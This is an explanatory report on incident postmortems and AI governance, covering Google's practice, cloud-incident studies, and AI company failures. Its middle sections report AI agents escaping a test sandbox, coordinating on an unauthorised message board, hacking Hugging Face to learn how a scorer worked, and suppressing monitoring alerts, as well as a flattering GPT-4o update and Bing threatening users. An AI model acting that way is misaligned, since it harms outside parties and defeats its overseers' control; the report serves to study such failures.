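The team first writes down what happened and when, how it affected users, and what engineers did to stop it. It then looks for the causes, for example by asking why the fault occurred, why that cause arose, and so on. Senior engineers check that the draft's analysis is deep enough and that the fixes have the right priority. The team shares the document widely and adds it to a collection of past incidents. New engineers sometimes re-enact a past incident as training.

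Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) write in *Postmortem Action Items* that Google gives each fix proposed in a postmortem an owner, an entry in the bug-tracking system and a priority, from P0 (a high risk that the incident will recur without the fix) to P3 (a trivial risk). A postmortem about a failure that users noticed must include at least one P0 or P1. The wording of each fix should make clear when the work is finished, so "Add an alert whenever the service returns more than 1% errors" is better than "investigate monitoring".

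Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that answers questions about bookings. On Monday, it releases a model update trained to give shorter answers. On Tuesday, customers start complaining about cancellation fees that the chatbot did not mention. On Wednesday, an engineer connects the complaints to the update and restores the previous version within 20 minutes.

The team identifies three contributing causes. The training rewarded short answers, and leaving out the fee made them shorter. The test suite checked whether answers were true but not whether they were complete. The team's dashboard tracked customer satisfaction, which had gone up. Someone then proposes five action items.

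| Proposed action item | Effect |
|---|---|
| Be more careful with updates that change the length of answers | None that anyone could check |
| Investigate tests for completeness | The owner could close it after an afternoon's reading |
| Refund the affected customers | Repairs the damage, but the next update is just as risky |
| Alert an engineer if complaints about fees double in a day | Changes monitoring, so a similar fault should end sooner |
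| Before each release, ask 300 questions about cancellations and block the release if any answer omits the fee (owner: Maya, due 14 March) | Changes the release gate for every later version |

Only the last two change engineering practice, and only once someone has built them. Until then, even Maya's test is just a plan with a due date. A useful check is whether the next release would go differently if everyone at the meeting had left the company. Lunney and colleagues also warn against alerts that would catch only the last failure. For example, an alert about fees would not help if the chatbot next stopped mentioning visas.

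### Leaving out the blame

Google asks the people writing a postmortem to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had, because people who expect punishment may hide facts that the team needs. Blaming someone can also distract from the fix. If the travel company disciplined the engineer who approved the update, its test suite would still have the same gap. Google's second chapter on *Postmortem Culture*, from a later book, criticises an action item to make humans "less error-prone", arguing that changing automated systems is more reliable than changing people.

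Google names one owner for the postmortem and one for each action item, so someone is responsible for the repair. This partly answers the objection that if nobody is at fault, nobody has to answer for the failure. In an example in the second chapter, a hypothetical vice-president insists that somebody must have known the change was a bad idea. The chapter suggests asking instead what warning signs there were and why people dismissed them.

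Engineers would probably learn most of what they need to know from that question, but a company needs a separate process for dealing with a manager who keeps dismissing warnings. Google says its postmortems have reduced outages but gives no figures.

### A space research centre that kept repeating its failures

In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues expected to find good habits at a national space research centre, where software faults can be catastrophic. They interviewed ten engineers from its flight software department, which supports about 15 space missions. They also used five pilot interviews from defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry.

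None of the ten engineers described a formal way of gathering lessons. They studied failures to fix them, and any wider reflection depended on a motivated individual or on how much damage the failure could do. Some did not distinguish a lesson from a repair, including one who said that the lesson learned from an issue would be to fix it.

Eight respondents said that writing lessons down was informal and left to the individual, and half said that their teams did not document lessons. Any notes they made were scattered across issue trackers, comments on code changes, meeting minutes and a wiki that most of them barely knew about.

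Engineers shared lessons mostly in conversation, at daily meetings or over coffee, and the lessons rarely reached other projects. They all relied on the same senior colleague for advice, which is fragile in a department where, according to one participant, someone joins and someone leaves every six months.

Engineers applied old lessons to new work just as haphazardly. Five consulted earlier problems, usually because they happened to remember one. The senior colleague had one questionnaire for examining a failure and another for applying past lessons during design. Nobody else mentioned them, and the senior colleague admitted being unable to make people use them.

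All ten had seen the same kinds of failure return. In two cases, a failure prompted a change that lasted because of a procedure or a written rule. In the first, a project manager phoned in tears because a satellite would not start, and a senior colleague recognised a fault that the team had fixed three months earlier. The incident led to a modelling group, a test process and a research project. In the second, another team wrote a guideline after a problem recurred, and the problem did not return because new staff followed the guideline.

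Rules had little effect when no one enforced them. The centre's software guidelines were 150–200 pages long. A space agency standard required teams to collect lessons, but they did not do so on every project. Some engineers thought that standards, tests and code review already prevented repeated failures, so they saw less need to study past ones.

The engineers mainly blamed a lack of time. Project funding tended to run out before anyone could reflect, and some dreaded another meeting. They said hardware teams at the centre were more rigorous because hardware mistakes cost more to correct. One engineer disputed that software was cheap to fix, because getting approval to update equipment on the space station could take up to a year.

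These are engineers' own accounts, and the department considered itself an informal research institute. Two of the ten also co-wrote the paper, although they took no part in the analysis. The study shows where learning broke down, but not how often failures recurred. The pilot interviews suggest the problem also exists outside this centre. An engineer in the car industry said action items went into a wiki or an email, but did not know whether anyone made sure they were completed.

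### Unfinished fixes and repeated outages

Google's tracking system does not solve the problem of follow-up either. Lunney and colleagues call poor follow-up the most common shortcoming in the thousands of postmortems Google has conducted. Teams closed high-priority items faster on average, but among the items still open, high-priority P1s were almost as old as lower-priority P3s. A high priority seems to speed up many fixes but not help those that stall. Lunney and colleagues do not report what share of action items teams complete, which would be the most useful number.

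Teams often do not write up a failure completely or draw a clear lesson from it. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) examined 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's (2023) slides summarising the study, the researchers had excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem, and the lesson was unclear in 37.5% of the rest. Only about 41% of the incidents (0.65 × 0.625) therefore had both a complete postmortem and a clear lesson. Satarin does not report whether anyone acted on those lessons.

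A team can also understand a failure but not fix it in time. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions triggered a major outage at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The company planned changes to stop a single update from causing such widespread damage. Seventeen days later, before it had finished them, another update spread through the whole network and caused a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Gergely, *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*). Cloudflare (2025) believed the unfinished work would have helped prevent the second outage. The company later announced that the work was complete.

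Google's second chapter describes a more encouraging case. Engineers retried a routine shutdown of one rack of servers, and a bug made the software treat an empty list of machines as a list of all of them. Within minutes, it erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Engineers then spent several weeks auditing the software and adding checks. A similar incident happened three years later, but the earlier fixes made it much smaller, an improvement that a count of repeat incidents would miss.

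Such counts also depend on what researchers mean by a repeat. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied 653 incidents from a year of Microsoft's email service. Of these, 163 had a new category of cause, and the rest, about 75%, repeated a known one. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) instead scored how relevant past incidents were to new ones, and found a close match for only 18.8% of the new ones.

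The 75% figure does not measure how many lessons Microsoft's engineers forgot. One category is simply bugs in the code, and its 15 incidents may have had nothing else in common. Chen and colleagues also found that 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, possibly before a permanent fix was ready. One kind of network problem caused 22 incidents in a week.

Better evidence of forgotten lessons comes from the software company Salesforce. In *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, Saha and Hoi (2022) analysed over 2,000 investigations of serious incidents there. Repeated incidents persisted throughout the period and took about as long to resolve as new ones. They attribute this largely to the lack of a way to reuse past investigations. This is plausible, but the data may leave out repeats that engineers recognised and fixed quickly, before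 they became serious enough to include.

Repeat incidents are hard to count from outside a company. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found no stated cause for about 46% of the outages it examined at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its own. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) could help researchers look for repeats, since it collects 950 public reports from five cloud systems, with 911 causes and 832 remedies. Internal records have problems too. Teams at Microsoft's cloud service labelled causes by hand, using categories that *AutoARTS* (2023) describes as ambiguous and incomplete.

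### When the failing part is a trained model

Many serious failures in AI services are ordinary computing problems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs language models. About 60% came from the software that runs the models, mostly because requests timed out or the system ran out of resources. Only about five incidents involved invalid outputs caused by wrong settings.

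The usual methods can reduce such faults. After engineers changed how the system handled long requests, one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues checked that no other fix or increase in capacity coincided with the change. Such measurements of a fix's effect are rare, though this one covers only one customer and two months. Timeouts still caused about 38 of the 156 severe incidents in the next three months.

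Engineers ended 28% of the 156 incidents by changing code or settings, the slowest kind of remedy. In 48%, they did nothing beyond monitoring, including cases where the fault cleared by itself. These figures cover only how engineers restored service and leave out what they changed afterwards, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone kept the lesson.

Failures in a model's answers are harder to detect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services from 2020 to 2024. People had to report 38.3% of the AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services. The AI incidents also took 72% longer to resolve on average. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may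 shrink as they mature. But monitors that count errors and delays would not have detected the travel company's problem, because its chatbot gave fluent answers on time.

The cause is also hard to isolate. Chen and colleagues point out that unexpected output can come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, a bug or misuse by the customer. When the model itself is at fault, the problem usually isn't in any single line of code. To confirm that rewarding short answers caused the omissions, the travel company would have to retrain the model without that reward and compare the two versions. Few teams would do this when they can end the incident by restoring the old version in 20 minutes, so the diagnosis in the postmortem remains a guess.

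A fix can then change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A programmer can often correct one function without affecting the rest of a program, but all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. If the travel company rewards answers that mention fees, the chatbot may start warning about fees on bookings that have none. The team therefore has to retest much more than the original fault.

Teams can sometimes avoid this by putting the fix outside the model. Chen and colleagues describe a weakness that let an attacker change a language model's response using characters that the model could read but users couldn't see. Engineers added code to remove those characters from the user's request, without changing the model.

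Finally, a model can pass a new test and still have the fault, partly because its answers vary. If the chatbot omits the fee in 1% of its answers, a test with one question would miss the problem 99% of the time, while one with 300 independent questions would miss it about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). More questions do not help if they differ from what customers ask. If the chatbot omits the fee only in long conversations and Maya's test uses single questions, every version could pass, and Maya could complete the action item while customers still paid fees they hadn't been told about.

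## What AI companies changed after their own failures

AI companies sometimes publish an account of a failure and promise to change how they work. Four such cases, from 2016 to 2026, include enough detail to compare what happened, whether a principle already covered it, what the company said it would change, whether it made the change, and whether the failure happened again. In the latest and best documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into another company after weeks of warning signs that OpenAI had partly noticed.

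### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In its apology on 25 March, the company said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. It promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users.

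A week after the launch, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. The bot posted about taking drugs and flooded its followers with repeated messages until the company took it down again.

Microsoft had not published any AI principles before the 2016 attack on its chatbot Tay, so the case can't show whether principles would have helped. The company seems to have changed its design afterwards, because its next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. In 2017, however, Zo still told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was "very violent". In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users during long conversations, and the company limited each conversation to five questions. Nobody had taught Bing to do this the way Twitter users had taught Tay, so a perfect defence against the 2016 attack would not have prevented it.

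### The flattering ChatGPT update

When OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the ratings from trial users looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. In May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could now block a launch, even if the other results were good.

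There is some evidence that OpenAI did add the tests. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 includes a sycophancy test, on which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In a sample of real conversations, the GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the latest GPT-4o.

These are the only before-and-after figures in the four cases, and they suggest the failure changed both the test suite and the product. However, OpenAI designed and scored the test itself, and the system card does not give a score that would stop a release.

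The problem may not have gone away. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. The states allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. To show that the 2025 failure recurred, they would have to prove that versions released after the fix behaved this way.

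### Anthropic's three faults

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, started complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic published a postmortem that September describing three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

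None of Anthropic's principles dealt with accidental faults like these. The closest was a promise never to reduce quality because of high demand, which the company said it had kept. Another principle, privacy, slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Anthropic's tests had also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

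By the time it published the postmortem, Anthropic had made some specific repairs, such as replacing a fast, approximate calculation with a slower, exact one and adding a check for unexpected characters. It was still planning broader changes, including more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the live service.

In April 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem after complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code. The company blamed three changes, one of which had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. As in 2025, users had noticed a decline that Anthropic's tests did not initially reveal, although the earlier faults had not come back.

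### The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation the same day with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

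Agents had been breaking OpenAI's limits for at least two months by then. They left messages for each other in an internal service meant to supply them with software, and they also used it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
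| 26 May | Agents that were supposed to be offline reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity around then, but OpenAI describes no halt |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test probed the internal network and set off a security alert | Responders traced the alert to the test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the software service, and responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
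| 8 July | Agents got back online and set up a new message board | OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |

Most of the events before 8 July were near misses for people outside OpenAI, though not all of them stayed inside the company. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training task also used Hugging Face logins that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

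OpenAI's two accounts of the warning signs differ slightly. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

One reason is that the decision-makers did not have all the information. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet a team had seen agents using a message board in May, and responders had found one on 27 June, eight days before the leaders had to decide what to do. OpenAI was still reviewing how this happened when it published its report.

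Responders also dealt with the July outage mainly as a security problem. They removed the login details that agents had shared, blocked the weakness the agents had exploited and reported it to the software's maker. That would have been reasonable for an ordinary bug, but the agents still had a reason to look for another way out, and they found one about a day after testing resumed.

The test itself was part of that reason. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Investigating why agents kept attacking the software service might have revealed this pattern before testing resumed.

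The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI used elsewhere. Its chain-of-thought monitoring, software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual product safeguards for the tests to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

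Staff may have taken the warnings less seriously because they had seen similar incidents before. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them. If staff expect models to escape now and then, they may see another escape as a reason to fix a bug rather than to stop a test.

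Finally, OpenAI lacked a clear rule for when to stop a test. It already had an incident response plan, but after the attack it said it needed to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond and who can pause a test. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating without permission and probing the network, so they did not need to learn this from another failure story. A rule requiring them to stop the test whenever agents tried to get around its limits might have helped more.

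Ignoring a near miss can be especially harmful during training. An ordinary software bug usually stays the same until someone fixes it, but training can reinforce a model's misbehaviour if nobody stops it. The agents that created the new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. If OpenAI had acted in May, it might have closed the security gap and prevented the model from learning some of these habits.

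This explanation depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR's researchers were not asked to examine the events in May, OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and they saw only one agent's transcript from before the 6 July rebuild. Their account of the July outage and the restart is also based largely on what OpenAI told them, so it can't establish why managers did not stop the tests for longer.

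### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI responded much more strongly after 19 July than it had to the earlier warnings. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

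These pauses had other causes besides the attack. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its upcoming model Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security requirements. Internal tests had suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards both to the attack and, separately, to Astra's abilities, so the incident and the written framework may each have contributed.

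The plan that OpenAI published in August covers most stages of development.

| Area | Promised change | Progress by 26 August, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions | Expanding the first and building the second |
| Testing | Run risky code in more isolated environments with no direct internet access | Required for high-risk work, with further restrictions under way |
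| Restarting work | Resume research only with the new controls | Some work was slowly resuming, while other work needed more upgrades |
| Monitoring | Check the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests | Required, but automatic shutdown was still in development |
| Incident response | Define when to escalate a problem and who can stop a test | Still developing the rules |

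The technical report makes the plan sound more complete than it was. It labels six lists of measures "Changes made", but OpenAI introduces five of them with phrases such as "is strengthening" or "is expanding". The plan also has no named owners or deadlines.

Under the most useful new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the test continued because staff did not think they needed to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default for severe alerts, although it is unclear whether that day's alert would have counted as severe.

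OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. If engineers used an incident to improve a monitor, the monitor's success on that incident is weak evidence that it will catch the next one. The events of 27 June also show that an alert does not guarantee a halt.

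The two investigations also emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's summary acknowledges that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers. However, they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. A fix that only hid the answers better would not have removed this motive.

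Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan to change training as well as security is therefore sensible, but the training changes are harder for outsiders to check than the security changes.

Later evidence of progress is mixed. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. The 30-minute rule cannot work if the alert never reaches anyone. But OpenAI did find the problem and disclose it. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November the company announced that four independent organisations would monitor its systems during testing before release. This could eventually provide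 outside evidence, but the announcement does not show that the monitoring has happened or that it can stop a release.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Principle or rule already in place | Promised change | Evidence of the change | Whether the failure recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | No published AI principles | Better protection against malicious users | The next chatbot avoided some sensitive topics | Yes, within a week; later chatbots had related problems |
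| GPT-4o, 2025 | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | Sycophancy tests, and behaviour problems that can block a launch | OpenAI published test results for GPT-5 | Less often in OpenAI's tests; states allege similar behaviour |
| Anthropic's faults, 2025 | A promise not to reduce quality because of demand, which did not cover accidents | More sensitive tests and continuous checks of the live service | Anthropic described specific repairs | Different faults caused another decline in 2026 |
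| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Limits on internet access and communication, and an incident response plan | More isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and clearer rules for stopping tests | OpenAI reported pauses and new requirements | Yes, after the repair in early July; evidence since August is limited |

The GPT-4o case is the best evidence that an incident changed practice, because OpenAI later published results from the kind of test it had promised. The Model Spec had given the company a standard to test against. In the 2026 case, OpenAI had already set limits on its agents and seen them break those limits, but it did not stop the tests until the agents had harmed another company.

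The cases also suggest that companies find it easier to prevent an exact repeat than a similar failure. Anthropic fixed its three faults, but other changes later made its product worse. OpenAI closed the route its agents had used in June, but they found another in July. An engineer who checked only whether the original bug had returned would consider both fixes successful.

### California's lawsuit

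Companies may also make changes because they fear regulators or courts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

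The state also says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to connect the agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public. A court may be able to settle such disagreements because it can demand records that METR's researchers did not see.

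The lawsuit cannot have caused the changes OpenAI made in July and August, although the company may have expected legal trouble from the start. The lawsuit is a more plausible cause of later changes. OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators on the day California sued, but it could have been arranging the evaluations for months, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted them.

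Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter far more to a company of its size than a $400,000 fine.

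OpenAI had also come under pressure earlier. Three days after it disclosed the attack, executives at other AI companies were calling for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI said that day that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. How much OpenAI would have changed or published if the attack had stayed private therefore can't be known.

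The weeks before the attack provide some evidence on that question. While the public did not know that agents were escaping, OpenAI fixed individual weaknesses and resumed testing. After the attack became public, the company paused major training runs and moved staff to safety and security work. The harm was also much greater by then, so publicity does not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that near misses get less attention when nobody outside the company knows about them.

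### What companies leave out

The published cases are probably not typical. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The undisclosed incidents may have been less serious, or OpenAI may have handled them better or worse. Without records of them, nobody can use the published cases to estimate how often the company learns from its failures.

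Even an outside investigation depends on what a company allows. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the researchers back twice when they needed more data. It also chose which dates they could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions, but admit that when making judgement calls in drafting the report, they considered that criticism might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

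Lawsuits could make companies less open too, as McGregor warned. California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about monitoring and a research report the company published a month later. But without the state's investigation, the public might not have learned that there were more than 80 incidents.

Companies also tend to publish their plans before anyone can know whether they work. OpenAI announced its sycophancy fixes within a week of withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Its 2026 report came out while engineers were still building many of the promised controls. Early publication helps other companies that might have the same weakness, but the company has to follow it with a second report. For the 2026 plan, that report could cover which controls are running, how often staff have paused a test under the 30-minute rule, and how many times agents have escaped since. It should also include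 the number of tests so that readers can calculate the escape rate.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to run the models involved and examine their training data. For the Hugging Face attack, investigators would also need OpenAI's internal messages from May to early July to find out who knew about the earlier escapes and why the tests continued.

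## What ethics boards and company principles stopped or changed

OpenAI had limits for its agents but no clear rule about who could stop a test. Companies set up ethics boards to provide that kind of check on products, ideally before anything goes wrong. At Google, IBM, Microsoft and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, these boards stopped, delayed or restricted at least six products. But executives ignored outside advice, rewrote principles and, a few years later, returned to shelved ideas.

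### The powers a board needs

There are two main kinds of ethics board. An outside board is made up of people such as academics, lawyers and campaigners, who advise the company part-time. An internal review committee is made up of employees, usually managers and specialists, who examine proposed products or deals as part of their jobs. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions are binding.

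A board's ability to change a product depends mostly on four things. It needs to see products before release, because a board that learns about a product when it is announced can only comment on it. It also needs a veto, because otherwise the company can ignore its advice. If it can publish its findings, ignoring them may at least damage the company's reputation. Members are also freer to object if the company did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them.

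| Board | Sees products before release | Can stop a product | Can publish | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council, 2019 | Closed before it could | Advice only | Closed before it could | Outsiders chosen by Google |
| Google Cloud's deal committee | Yes | Yes | Google decides | Employees |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Yes | Advice only | Yes, through a university group | Outsiders |
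| Axon's advisory council, since 2022 | A limited number each year | Advice only | Axon has released a yearly report | Outsiders, led by an Axon executive |
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses panel | Yes, if they meet its criteria | It can hold them back or set conditions | Microsoft decides | Employees |

None of these boards had both a veto and the freedom to publish.

### Google's principles and its ten-day council

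In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used Google's software to help analyse drone footage. Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and about a week later it published its AI Principles. The principles listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

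The protest ended Google's part in Maven before the principles existed, but they may have influenced a later decision. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

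In spring 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI and closed it ten days later, as TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council* reported. Employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people. The council changed no products. In both cases, pressure from Google's own staff changed the company's plans.

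### Products that Google's and IBM's committees turned down

Google's internal committees achieved more. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report based on interviews with AI ethics heads at Google, Microsoft and IBM, describes several products the companies refused or restricted.

In September 2020, Google Cloud considered building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. The unit wanted a share of the market for AI credit scoring, which it expected to become worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known as Lemonaid, reviewed the deal in October and voted unanimously against it. The committee reasoned that the system would learn from past lending and could repeat past discrimination. It also told the sales team to skip all deals related to creditworthiness until researchers had found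 better ways to combat bias.

This is probably the clearest case of a principle stopping a product. Google Cloud already sold AI to banks for other purposes and wanted to enter this market, so it would probably have pursued the deal without the committee. The committee also turned its decision into a standing rule for later deals, changing practice. But the client could still have hired another company, and if that company had been less careful, loan applicants would have been no better off.

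In 2020, Google's company-wide review council of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers held back new features for reading emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. Google had sold a service with the same weakness since 2015, which sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A second committee, at Google Cloud, placed that service under review in 2021, but it stayed on sale pending a decision. A committee probably finds it easier to refuse a product that has no customers yet than to withdraw one already on sale.

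Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's ethics board of about 20 department leaders rejected a client's request to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would work well enough and intrude less on privacy. Six months later, IBM announced that it was giving up face recognition altogether, so the refusal may have blocked the product only a few months before the company's business decision would have.

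### When a rival was ahead

In 2021, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics team. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google gave its ethical commitments lower priority as it hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, according to 18 current and former employees and internal documents cited in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal.

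Former employees who speak to reporters may be unusually critical, and the investigation does not show what a slower release would have improved. But the contrast with credit scoring is plausible, because refusing the lending deal meant giving up a possible future market, while delaying Bard seemed to threaten Google's existing search business.

In February 2025, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. The new principles still mention human oversight, international law and human rights. Employees who object to a military contract can no longer quote a company promise not to build weapons,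 as they could for more than six years. The removal does not show that Google has built a weapon.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon created an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, staffed the board and published its reports. After a year of meetings, the board advised Axon not to develop face-matching products, including for body cameras. The *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* says the board found the technology not yet reliable enough and was particularly concerned about unequal performance across races and genders.

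In June 2019, Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to a statement by its chief executive, Rick Smith, quoted in the magazine Complex.

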